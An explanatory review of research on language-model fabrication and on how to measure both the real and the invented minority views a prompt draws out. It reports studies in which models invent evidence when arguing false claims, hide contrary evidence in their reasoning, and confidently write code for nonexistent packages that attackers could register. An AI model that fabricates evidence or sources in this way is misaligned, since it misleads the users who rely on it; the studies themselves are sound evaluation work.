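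A prompt can also presuppose that a claim is true. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into prompts with five levels of presupposition. For the anthrax theory, the weakest would be a neutral question such as "Did anthrax cause the Black Death?" and the strongest would be a demand for an article, with citations, showing that it did. Even with reasoning turned on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level.

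When someone wants the case for a minority view, a model that argues for a false claim isn't necessarily doing anything wrong, but it shouldn't invent evidence. The researchers read 240 replies in which two open models had supported a false claim, and found fabricated evidence in about 12%, almost always when the prompt asked for an article or report. In 43% of the replies, the models' reasoning showed them misrepresenting facts or leaving out evidence against the claim. A student who asks for "a well-sourced essay defending the anthrax theory" is more likely to get invented sources than one who asks what Twigg argued.

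### Packages that nobody published

Programmers build software from *packages*, ready-made pieces of code that anyone can download from a public registry. A model can easily write code that uses a package that doesn't exist. This is dangerous because an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfill. Some named a package that didn't exist, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. One request said the user was on a deadline and needed a JavaScript package called dotenv-vault-lite. No such package exists, but 16 of the 17 models wrote code for it. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, added installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip.

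Ten of the twelve requests for nonexistent JavaScript packages fooled at least 16 models. Overall, the models went along with 94% of such requests, but with only 14% of those that misspelled the name of a real package. A misspelled name is easier to catch than a well-formed one like the "Padua school".

Larger models were much better at noticing impossible tasks but only somewhat better at noticing fictional names.

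| Models | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% |

The table gives the share of requests that led to fabrication. A model can learn from a textbook that a task is impossible and apply the lesson to new cases, but no textbook lists the packages that nobody has written. Two thirds of the fabrications were confident, meaning they came with no caveat. The models were almost never too cautious, wrongly refusing only one of 1,547 similar requests that they could have fulfilled.

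The framing of a request also seemed to matter. Fabrication was most common when the request sounded like settled, routine work, with rates of 64% for "For our internal docs, write a short example" and 63% for "We're modernizing a service and need to". The rate was 44% for requests that began "Quick question" and 43% for those that began "I'm learning" and named the programming language. Rates for deadlines and requests from a boss fell in between, so pressure mattered less than whether the request sounded like an open question.

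That comparison is weaker than the others because each request appeared in only one framing, and the requests for internal documentation may have been harder. The framings ranked in the same order after the researchers adjusted for request type, but the margin of error on the 21-point gap runs from 8 to 34 points.

### From packages to views

The same pattern probably holds for minority views, but the percentages can't be applied to them. Even within programming, the fabrication rate ranged from 33% for Java features to 94% for JavaScript packages. Dasu and colleagues also didn't test any closed models, and PhantomBench's invented items include events, conferences and legal terms but not schools of thought.

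A request for minority views also differs from a request for a named package. When a student asks what minority positions scholars have taken on the Black Death, the question contains no false name, so the model has to supply the names itself, as it does when it lists references or authors. The closest equivalent to dotenv-vault-lite would be a student who half remembers a lecture and asks for a summary of the "Padua school". Asking for "the five main dissenting theories" falls between the two, since dissenting theories exist but there may not be five.

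Views are also harder to check than packages or papers. A programmer can look up a package in the registry within seconds, and a librarian can usually find out whether a paper exists. Nobody keeps a registry of opinions, and almost any position a model invents may have had a supporter somewhere. The attribution is easier to check than the view, because if the model credits the Padua school with a 1974 monograph, the student can search for it.

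It is probably safest to ask first whether any scholars have disputed the plague explanation, to say that "none that I know of" is an acceptable answer, and only then to ask who they were. None of these studies tested that sequence on minority views, and it could lead a model to leave out some real ones. In PhantomBench, the small models that were best at declining questions about invented things also declined more questions about real ones, so a cautious model might tell the student that nobody ever blamed anthrax.

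## Whether breadth must cost accuracy: the theoretical results

A model can avoid inventing the "Padua school" by saying little, but then it may also leave out Twigg. Several research groups have tried to determine mathematically whether that trade-off is unavoidable or just a fault of current models. Their proofs use very simplified versions of a language model, so how far the conclusions apply to real models depends on the assumptions.

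### Learning a language from examples

A program can easily be either accurate or broad, but doing both is hard because it has to produce correct strings that it hasn't seen. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) points out that a program that can output every possible string has complete breadth but no protection against errors, while one that only repeats its training examples avoids errors but has no breadth.

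In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study this as a game. A *language* here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences or all true statements about history. An opponent secretly picks one language, K, from a list of candidates given to the program, and reveals the strings of K one at a time, so that each appears eventually. After each string, the program outputs one that the opponent hasn't revealed yet. The output is *valid* if it belongs to K, but the program gets no feedback on whether it does. The program succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are valid.

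Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a program can succeed at this for every *countable* list of candidates, meaning any list, even an infinite one, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because earlier work had shown that for many such lists no program can identify K. Their program succeeds without identifying K. It moves to smaller and smaller candidates that still fit the examples, until everything it outputs is in K. However, it may end up using only a narrow part of K.

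For example, suppose the candidates are sets of whole numbers: all whole numbers, all those from 0 up, all those from −1 up, all those from −2 up, and so on. A program that always outputs a positive number larger than any it has seen is never wrong, because every candidate contains all the positive numbers. But it never outputs a negative number, even if K contains many of them.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) also requires *breadth*. The program's range, meaning the set of strings it could output, must eventually include every string in the reference set K that it hasn't seen. Together with validity, this amounts to complete coverage with no invention.

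In the whole-number game, the opponent can always prevent this. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the program's range is limited to numbers from 0 up. If that never happens, the opponent continues, K is the numbers from 0 up, and the program has failed. If it does happen, the opponent reveals −1, waits for the program to settle on the numbers from −1 up, then reveals −2, and so on. If this goes on forever, K is all whole numbers, but the program has kept returning to a range that leaves out nearly all the negative ones. Every program therefore fails on at least one candidate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use much the same argument to show that no program can always identify K.

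The program can't determine from its examples whether −6 is missing because it is invalid or because it hasn't come up yet. A model whose training data never mentioned a smallpox theory of the Black Death has the same problem.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that validity and breadth are incompatible for every list of candidates from which no program can identify K. Most lists of interest are of this kind. Their proof covers any model that writes one token at a time. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju later found a list for which no program can achieve both. Allowing the program to miss a finite number of strings doesn't help if the set of strings it can produce must eventually stop changing.

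These standards are very strict. A program fails on breadth if it permanently leaves out even one string, and on validity if it has any chance of outputting a false one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that language models commonly give every string some positive probability, so they fail the validity standard. Users care much more about how often a model invents things than about whether it ever could.

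### Learning from examples of what is false

The result changes if the program also receives *negative examples*, strings marked as not belonging to K. In the whole-number game, the program could then treat K as all whole numbers until it receives a negative example, and after that start its range just above the largest excluded number it has received. If K is the numbers from −5 up, the program eventually receives −6 as a negative example, and its range is then exactly right. If K is all whole numbers, the program never receives a negative example, so its initial range stays correct. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with negative examples, validity and breadth are compatible for every countable list.

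They take this as evidence that post-training can reduce hallucination without causing mode collapse, because human feedback tells a model what not to output. This is encouraging, but actual feedback provides much less information than the proof requires. In the game, the program eventually learns the status of every string. Human raters see only a small sample of possible answers, and few of them would notice a false claim about an obscure historian. Raters also often judge which of two answers is better, rather than whether each is true. Zhang and colleagues found that those judgments tend to favor typical answers.

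### Partial breadth and occasional errors

*Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) treats breadth as a matter of degree. Suppose we list the strings of K in a fixed order and calculate what share of the first thousand the program ever outputs, then of the first million, and so on. The program's *density* is roughly the share it maintains as we count more strings.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original program has a density of zero on some languages. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that a newer program guarantees a density of one half for every countable list of languages and makes only finitely many errors. No program can guarantee a higher density, because the opponent can reveal half of the strings first. By this measure, a program can achieve the greatest breadth any program can guarantee and still stop making errors.

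But a program can be broad on average and leave large gaps. The same paper finds that the trade-off returns for *local breadth*, which requires the program to cover a good share of every long stretch of the list. This matters for minority views because a model could cover half of all historical theories and still leave out every unusual one about the Black Death.

Time limits also bring the trade-off back. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) count a string only if the program outputs it before a deadline, which is later for strings further down the list. They prove that for some lists of candidates, any program that eventually stops making errors can end up with a density of zero, however generous the deadlines are. A density of one half becomes possible again if the program may keep making errors at a rate that shrinks toward zero and the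 deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's position.

For example, suppose the deadline for the string in position i is step i². The error rate after t steps then has to shrink more slowly than 1/√t, which is 1% at 10,000 steps and 0.1% at a million. This is the best theoretical argument for letting a model guess, because a program that outputs only what is certainly safe misses the deadline for too much of K.

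*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows a program to make errors forever, as long as their long-run share of its outputs stays below a given limit. It covers uncountable collections of languages, for which Kleinberg and Mullainathan's guarantee doesn't hold.

In one example, the strings come in batches of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Once the opponent reveals one string from a batch, the rest of that batch is safe to output. When the batch runs out, the opponent chooses between two new ones, and the program has to guess which. The first 100 batches last 5,050 steps, so by then the program has made at most 100 errors, or about 2% of its outputs. After 500,500 steps, the error rate is at most 0.2%. Errors become rarer, but no program can avoid them altogether.

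However, allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues constructed a collection for which every program's density can be held to zero, no matter how many errors the program is allowed to make. They leave open whether a higher error rate would increase breadth for any other collection in their version of the game, which has no deadlines.

They also point out that a program can keep its error rate low by repeating correct strings, even if many of its distinct outputs are wrong. The same problem affects tests that count every item in a model's lists, including repeats.

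### Facts that no pattern reveals

The language game gives the program unlimited examples, but real training text is finite and mentions many facts once or not at all. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* introduced the argument that this alone makes a base model produce errors, and Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to questions and abstentions.

The argument concerns *arbitrary facts*, such as birthdays, which nobody could work out from other facts. The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer and that every candidate answer is equally likely beforehand.

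Facts seen only once in training can be used to estimate how often unseen facts will come up. Suppose a training text has ten sentences that give birthdays: four for Ada, three for Ben, and one each for Cora, Dev and Eli. If you cover one sentence at random, there is a 30% chance that it is about Cora, Dev or Eli, in which case the other nine sentences don't mention that person. This suggests that the next birthday sentence also has about a 30% chance of being about someone new. The model's errors come from people it has never read about. It may get Cora's birthday right, since it has seen it.

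Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by N, w is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Suppose a calibrated model trains on a billion examples of people's birthdays, and 200 million of them are about people whose birthday is given only once. Then s is 0.20, w is 364 and δ is zero, so the error rate is at least 18.9%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate of at most 20.0% in this case, so the lower bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

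A model avoids this floor by abstaining, because *calibrated* here means that its answers match the training text, not that they reflect the limits of its knowledge. Text about birthdays seldom includes statements like "I don't know when Eli was born". A model that gives this answer for every unfamiliar person produces it much more often than the text does, which makes δ large, so the guaranteed error rate can fall to zero.

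The first stage of training works against this. If δ isn't zero, a model can usually predict the training text better by scaling the probabilities of its more confident answers up or down, so training tends to push δ toward zero. Post-training doesn't have to push δ toward zero, and GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training than before. Developers could therefore use post-training to teach a model to abstain, but the errors will probably persist as long as most tests reward guessing.

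Kalai and colleagues propose adding to test questions the penalty for a wrong answer and an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above the threshold that matches that penalty. Users can put a similar instruction in their own prompts, though the proof doesn't show that a model would follow it.

The argument is weaker for views than for birthdays. Its general form subtracts the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones from the guaranteed error rate. For a birthday, this ratio is only 2 to 364, counting "I don't know" as valid. But suppose a question about the Black Death has 200 plausible answers, and scholars have held 50 of them. The ratio is then 50 to 150, which lowers the guaranteed error rate by 33 percentage points, possibly to zero. The names, dates and book titles attached to a view are much closer to arbitrary facts. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect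 a false attribution than a position that nobody has ever held.

### Why more computation cannot supply a missing fact

A model can't work out an arbitrary fact by thinking for longer. Zhao and colleagues prove this by following the information from the true answer to the model's reply:

true answer → trained model → everything the model writes → final reply

What the model writes can depend on the true answer only through what the model learned in training. The proof uses *mutual information*, written I, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Each step can lose information but can't add any, so

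I(answer; final reply) ≤ I(answer; everything written) ≤ I(answer; model)

A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. If a question has m equally likely answers and the model holds I bits of information about the right one, then

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ m

For a birthday, m is 365 and log₂ m is about 8.5. The next table gives the guaranteed error rates, counting abstentions as errors.

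| What the model has stored | Information | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 88% |
| The month | 3.6 bits | 46% |
| The exact date | 8.5 bits | 0% |

The inequality gives only a minimum error rate. The real error rates in the first two rows would be much higher, because a random guess at a date is wrong 99.7% of the time, and a random guess within the right month is wrong about 97% of the time.

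Besides thinking, Zhao and colleagues' proof covers any series of queries to the same model, even if each query depends on earlier replies. Rewording a question, asking for a list or sampling repeatedly therefore can't produce information that the model doesn't contain. The proof doesn't apply if the user or a search engine supplies something new, such as Twigg's name.

This is compatible with the finding that thinking helps models recall rare facts. The limit depends on what the model has stored, not on what it would say first. If the model has stored the exact date, the guaranteed minimum error rate is zero, even if the model always gives the wrong date when it answers directly. Thinking could then raise its accuracy from 0% to 100% without violating the limit. Zhao and colleagues call such cases *compute-limited*, and use *information-limited* for cases where the model has stored too little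 information. The student can't tell which kind of case a question is, because the model may reply just as fluently in both.

The proof also doesn't show that longer thinking must cause more fabrication. That depends on whether thinking makes a model answer more often, which Zhao and colleagues could settle only by experiment.

### Applying the theory to minority views

The theoretical work closest to the question of minority views is *Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025), which requires a program's outputs to include groups in about the same proportions as its examples. If a third of the examples are pictures of rabbits, about a third of the outputs must be too. The paper proves that, for any countable list of languages and any finite number of groups that don't overlap, a program can do this and still eventually stop making errors. Representing minority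 groups proportionally therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy in the long run.

The guarantee is weak for very small groups because the proportions only have to match approximately. If the permitted gap is two percentage points, a program can leave out a view that appears in 1% of its examples. The proportions also come from the training text, where a group's opinion may be much rarer than in the population. Early on, the definition puts proportions before correctness, so a program may have to output something invalid to fill a group's share. A model that invents an opinion because the user asked for one from every group makes a similar mistake.

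None of these results models a particular elicitation prompt. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their game to prompts, but they treat a prompt as the opening words of a string that the program has to complete. Kalavasis and colleagues say that most of their results carry over to that version. Neither paper compares how the same model responds to "List five minority positions" and to "List any minority positions you know of, and stop when you run out".

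The results also don't prove that asking for minority views must increase fabrication. If a model has stored both the anthrax theory and the virus theory but usually mentions only one, a better prompt could bring out the other without adding anything false. If it has stored only one and the student insists on five, it has to invent the rest, repeat itself or say it has no more. The theorems allow all of these outcomes, so only experiments can show how often each happens.

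## How to measure recovery and fabrication together

An experiment on elicitation prompts has to use the same replies to count both the real views that a prompt brings out and the invented ones.

### Coverage and validity

Meng-Chen Wu and Umesh Bodhwani give a formula for each in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Let H be the reference set, the list of views that people really hold on a question, and let M be the list of views that the model gives. M ∩ H contains the views on both lists, and bars around a set mean the number of views in it. Then

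coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

Suppose people hold ten views on some question. A default prompt produces four views, all real. An elicitation prompt produces twelve, of which seven are real, including the original four.

| | Default prompt | Elicitation prompt | Added by the elicitation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views listed | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Real | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Invented | 0 | 5 | 5 |
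| Coverage | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Validity | 100% | 58% | 38% |

The elicitation prompt clearly succeeds on coverage, but coverage doesn't penalize unsupported views. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a system can look more pluralistic just by producing more views, even if nobody supports some of them. Validity does account for this, but the 58% score still overstates the prompt's benefit, because the user would have received four of the seven real views without it. The last column is more useful for deciding whether to ask for more, because it shows that only three of the eight extra views are real.

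The overall figures can also understate how well a prompt recovers minority views. If the four default views are the most widely held and the other six are minority views, the elicitation prompt raised coverage of minority views from zero to 50%. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking separately how many of the less common views a model finds.

They also recommend removing duplicates before counting. If two of the seven real entries reword other real entries, the reply contains only ten distinct views, five of them real, and both coverage and validity fall to 50%. Attribution needs a separate count. If the reply attributes two of the seven real views to the wrong people, 58% of its entries describe a real view, but only 42% also attribute it correctly.

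Both formulas are simple, but few researchers can apply them to opinions. Zhang and colleagues could report both figures for chemical elements because a complete list of elements exists. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralism in language models, published by October 14, 2026. Only four tested how well a model covers the range of views in a real population, and none did so for a particular country or social group.

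### Variety without a check on truth

Variety is easier to measure than coverage or validity because it needs no list of real views. Wright and colleagues measured *epistemic diversity*, the variety of claims about the world in a model's output, for 27 systems from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families. They tested 155 topics. Some were general, such as nuclear weapons, and others were people and events from 12 countries. Each topic had 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay. Each system answered each prompt twice, once from memory and once with excerpts from web pages in the prompt, which produced 1.7 million responses.

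A Llama model split the responses, three sentences at a time, into about 70 million separate claims. A program then put two claims in the same cluster if each implied the other. Clustering by similarity could have grouped contradictory claims, because a common similarity measure gives 0.94 out of 1 to "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" in it.

The researchers summarized the clusters with *Hill-Shannon diversity*, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a place:

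D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in cluster i. If a model produces K different claims equally often, D is K, and it is lower if a few claims dominate. Suppose two models each produce ten claims about the cause of the Black Death.

| Cause named | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plague | 8 | 6 |
| Anthrax | 1 | 1 |
| A virus | 1 | 1 |
| Smallpox, according to the invented "Padua school" | 0 | 1 |
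| Another invented theory | 0 | 1 |
| Hill-Shannon diversity | 1.9 | 3.4 |

For model A, the sum is 0.8 × 0.22 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.64, and exp(0.64) is 1.9. Model B scores nearly twice as high only because it invented two theories. Two more real theories would have raised its score just as much.

A model with many rare claims needs a larger sample before they all show up, so samples of equal size would make it look less diverse than it is. Wright and colleagues therefore trimmed the samples until all were about equally complete. They estimated completeness mainly from the share of claims that appeared only once, using the same reasoning as the proof about birthdays that appear once in training text. They call this completeness "coverage", meaning the share of a model's own range of claims that the sample captured, not the share of a reference set.

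Newer models scored higher in every family except Qwen, and GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o. But the top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, so search was at least 18.7% more diverse than the best model. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) incorrectly described GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than search; the correct figure is 15.7%. Adding web excerpts to the prompt raised the average score from about 940 to about 1,600. Compared with medium-sized models, small models scored about 220 points higher and large models about 190 points lower.

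Wright and colleagues checked whether the extracted claims matched the responses they came from and whether the clusters made sense, but not whether the claims were true. They acknowledge that diversity needs to be considered together with factuality. They came closest to checking truth when they compared claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and the local language. For five of the countries, the models' claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local-language ones. They reported the diversity of the claims that matched Wikipedia, but not the share that matched, which would have given a rough minimum for the share that were true.

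Each of their findings could therefore reflect real knowledge, invention or both. The higher scores of small models are the most suspicious. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more and so repeat themselves, but small models also make up more when they lack knowledge, as Smith and colleagues found with scholarly references. The gain from web excerpts is more likely to be real, since the model has pages to draw on. The rise over time probably includes some real knowledge too, because newer models generally recall more facts. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen claims from each model would show how much of the variety is true.

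Two other features of the study limit what we can learn from it about rare knowledge. The researchers chose only topics with a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article, which leaves out the most obscure ones. The clustering program also failed to group about 14% of the claims that belonged in a cluster, and each miss makes one claim look like two.

### Who compiles the reference set

Coverage and validity avoid this problem only if the reference set is good, and no list of real views is complete. In the example with ten views, suppose two of the five "invented" ones are real, but the people who compiled the list had never heard of them. There would then be twelve real views, and the results would change.

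| | Incomplete list | Complete list |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, default prompt | 40% | 33% |
| Coverage, elicitation prompt | 70% | 75% |
| Validity, elicitation prompt | 58% | 75% |
| Added views that are real | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The default prompt looked better than it was, and the elicitation prompt looked worse. This will happen often, because the views missing from a list tend to be the obscure ones that elicitation prompts are meant to bring out. The better such a prompt works, the more real views the scorer will count as fabrications.

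Surveys miss rare views when they sample too few people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had about 60 people per question. If 1% of the population holds a view, a random sample of 60 has a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of including nobody who holds it. A sample needs about 300 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* uses online discussions, which can include views that no survey designer would think to ask about, but only from people who post. A list drafted by a language model, like the one Fu and colleagues used, is likely to omit the same views that models omit from their answers.

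Wu and Bodhwani recommend recording who proposed each view, who judged it reasonable and where those judges disagreed. They also suggest deliberately looking for views that models rarely produce. Even a varied group of raters can't choose a view that is missing from the list they are given.

Yang and colleagues show how large the miscounting can be. They tested uses for everyday objects, lists of unrelated words, and Harry Potter fan fiction. The fresh human responses were all genuine, but 7% to 10% were not close enough in meaning to anything in the reference set. At the higher temperature, only 3% to 8% of the models' responses fell outside it. By this measure, the models' responses look more valid than people's, because they mostly stay close to the most typical human responses.

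Measured recovery also depends on how closely an answer must match the reference set. Across the object-uses experiments, the models covered 21% as much of the set as people did under a strict definition of a match, 40% under the standard one and 60% under a loose one. A loose definition also lets an invented view count as a real one that resembles it. Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out anything that matches nothing, as Majer and colleagues did with sentences in book reviews, but that can remove fabrications before they are counted.

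A better solution is to use the list only to identify known views and to treat unmatched items as unchecked rather than false. Researchers would then check each unmatched item, add the real ones to the list, and recalculate coverage for both prompts.

### Errors by judges

Checking thousands of items by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model do it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what the judge's mistakes do to the results. Let q₁ be the chance that it accepts a correct item (its *sensitivity*) and q₀ the chance that it rejects an incorrect one (its *specificity*). If the true share of correct items is θ, the share that the judge accepts is on average

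accepted = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀)

In their example, the judge accepts 90% of correct items and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. This judge overstates the share of correct items when the true share is below 75% and understates it when the true share is above 75%. It would give these results on average for the ten-view example.

| Items judged | Truly real | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Default reply | 100% | 90% |
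| Elicitation reply | 58% | 65% |
| Views added by elicitation | 38% | 53% |

The judge shrinks the gap between the two replies from 42 points to 25 and makes most of the added views look real, when most are invented.

Researchers can undo this error if they know how often the judge is wrong. Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (accepted + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

For the added views, that is (0.525 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.375, the true share. To estimate q₁ and q₀, people have to label a sample that the judge has also labeled. With 100 real and 100 invented items in that sample, the estimated share would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points by Lee and colleagues' formula, even if the judge then scored an unlimited number of items.

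The correction is valid only if the judge is wrong equally often on the labeled sample and on the items it scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that researchers need to justify using the same error rates for different models, and the same caution applies to different prompts. A judge that rejects 70% of inventions on familiar subjects might reject only half of them on obscure ones. It would then accept 65% of the added views, and the correction based on familiar subjects would put the share of genuine views at 58% instead of the true 38%. The human-labeled sample therefore has to include many of the obscure items that elicitation prompts produce. The same paper warns that when two results are nearly tied, even a small remaining error can put the wrong one ahead.

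An automated judge can also rank models well without being able to identify real views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that the automated version of OvertonBench ranks models much as people do, with a correlation of 0.88. But it predicts how well people will think a reply represents their own view, not whether every view in the reply exists. Researchers can't rely on a model alone to remove duplicate views either, because the models in *PERSPECTRA* overestimated the number of distinct viewpoints in a text.

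Human raters also make mistakes, and two raters can make the same one. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two raters scored five open models' answers to factual questions and agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both scored. A later audit found that both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, although the rules counted them as abstentions. The researchers changed 247 of 1,420 labels. Raters who marked "I know of no other positions" as wrong would overstate fabrication in the same way, even if they agreed with each other.

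### Sensitivity to wording

A single pair of prompts can't show whether asking for more views made the difference, because small changes in wording or layout can also change a model's answers. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) calls this *prompt multiplicity*. The study gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions from eight tests and varied the prompt in ways that should not matter, such as the order of the options.

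Reordering changed many individual answers but barely affected overall accuracy. On a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B got about 35% right in each of 20 orderings, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, but it changed its answer to 61% of the questions at least once. Llama 3 8B was about equally accurate and changed its answer to 31%. These figures are high partly because a single different answer in 20 counts as a change, and the models are old. Multiple-choice tests also provide little direct evidence about open-ended lists.

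The same thing could easily happen with views. If the anthrax theory appears under the elicitation prompt but not under the default prompt, it might also have appeared if the student had worded the default question differently. Researchers can check by using several versions of each prompt and testing whether the results differ more between the two types than within each type. They should also sample each version several times, so that they don't mistake a view that comes up once by chance for a reliable recovery.

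A web search doesn't remove this problem. In two of Ganesh and colleagues' tests, looking up documents improved accuracy but made some answers less consistent, because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents.

### Measuring confidence

A fabrication is more likely to mislead someone when the model sounds sure. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) measures certainty both in the wording of a claim and in the model's internal probabilities. These can differ, and an ordinary user sees only the wording.

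Sadi and colleagues asked models 142 questions in a complete form and again with a crucial detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A model should respond to the second version by asking which chief is meant. When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time, but otherwise they usually answered as if the question were complete.

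The models used a hedge such as "I think" or "might" in about 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their correct ones. A hedge therefore gives some warning of an error. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but answers without a hedge were still wrong 40% of the time. The *AUROC*, which is how often a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen correct one, counting ties as half, was 0.56. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

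The system prompt asked the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. Hedges are also hard to code consistently. The two raters agreed only moderately at first, then agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again.

Researchers can measure doubt without relying on wording by asking the same question repeatedly. If the answers differ in meaning, the model is probably guessing. *Semantic entropy* puts a number on this by grouping answers with the same meaning and calculating

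SE = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers that all mean the same thing score 0, and ten answers split evenly among five meanings score 2.3. This is closely related to Hill-Shannon diversity, which equals 2 raised to the power SE. A wide spread of answers that counts as valuable variety in one kind of study therefore counts as a sign of fabrication in another. Only a check on truth can settle which it is.

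Asking a question repeatedly also fails to catch errors the model makes every time. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, had Llama 3 8B answer questions from a reading-comprehension dataset ten times each. For about 12% of its hallucinations, the model gave the identical answer all ten times, so semantic entropy was zero and the answers looked completely certain. The percentage comes from one small model and one dataset, but it shows that consistent answers still need checking, since a "Padua school" that appears in all ten replies may not exist.

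Li and colleagues trained models to vary their phrasing more, which made many repeated errors easier to detect. For Llama 3 on that dataset, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.705 to as much as 0.759. Ganesh and colleagues found that common detection methods track consistency better than truth. On a test of popular misconceptions, all four methods they tried gave significantly different average scores to consistent and inconsistent answers, but none did so for correct and incorrect answers.

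Researchers can also ask a model whether it knows something before asking for the answer. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two errors. The *illusion rate* is how often the model judges that it knows an answer when it doesn't, and the *omission rate* is how often it judges that it doesn't know an answer when it does. A prompt that tells the model to list only positions it is sure of could lower the illusion rate and raise the omission rate, so researchers need to report both.

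For elicitation prompts, the most useful figure is the number of invented items the model states without any sign of doubt. If the model hedges two of the five invented views in the ten-view example, the other three are confident fabrications. The hedges help a reader only if the model hedges real views less often than invented ones.

### A test that would answer the question

A suitable experiment would ask the same model the same questions using different kinds of prompt. Some questions would be about published positions, such as explanations of the Black Death, and others would be about the opinions of groups that researchers can survey. These prompts would work for the Black Death.

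| Prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Default | "What have scholars said about the cause of the Black Death?" |
| Longer default | The same question, with a request for a long answer |
| Open elicitation | "List any minority positions you know of that scholars have taken on the cause of the Black Death." |
| Fixed number | "List five minority positions that scholars have taken on the cause of the Black Death." |

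Comparing an elicitation prompt with a longer default answer shows whether the prompt recovers more than extra length alone would. Comparing an open request with a request for a fixed number of positions shows whether the model invents positions to fill a quota. Evaluators should write each prompt in several wordings and run each wording several times.

Every prompt should also state that "none that I know of" is an acceptable answer. Researchers should count such replies separately, because if they count them as errors, a wrong guess scores no worse than an admission of not knowing. Sadi and colleagues' results show why a separate count is useful.

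| Form of the question | Correct | Wrong | Asked for clarification or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Detail missing | 32% | 35% | 34% |

With the detail missing, the models answered a slightly smaller share of all questions wrongly, but the answers they attempted were wrong more often. Someone who saw only the correct answers would mistakenly conclude that the missing detail had nearly doubled the errors.

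Next, the researchers would combine the items from all replies, merge duplicates, and hide which prompt produced each item. People would check every item that the default replies didn't contain. For a published position, they would look for the position and for evidence that the named scholar held it. For a group's opinion, they would need answers from members, because a view can fit a stereotype without anyone in the group holding it. They would label each item as real and correctly credited, real but credited to the wrong people, contradicted by the evidence, or not found.

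The "not found" category is hard to interpret because it mixes inventions with real views that left little trace. Invented controls can help separate them. The researchers would ask the same kinds of question about things that don't exist, such as minority positions on the cause of the "Velmar fever" of 1623, a made-up religious group's opinions on carbon emissions, or what the "Padua school" said about the Black Death. Every position the model supplies in reply is a fabrication.

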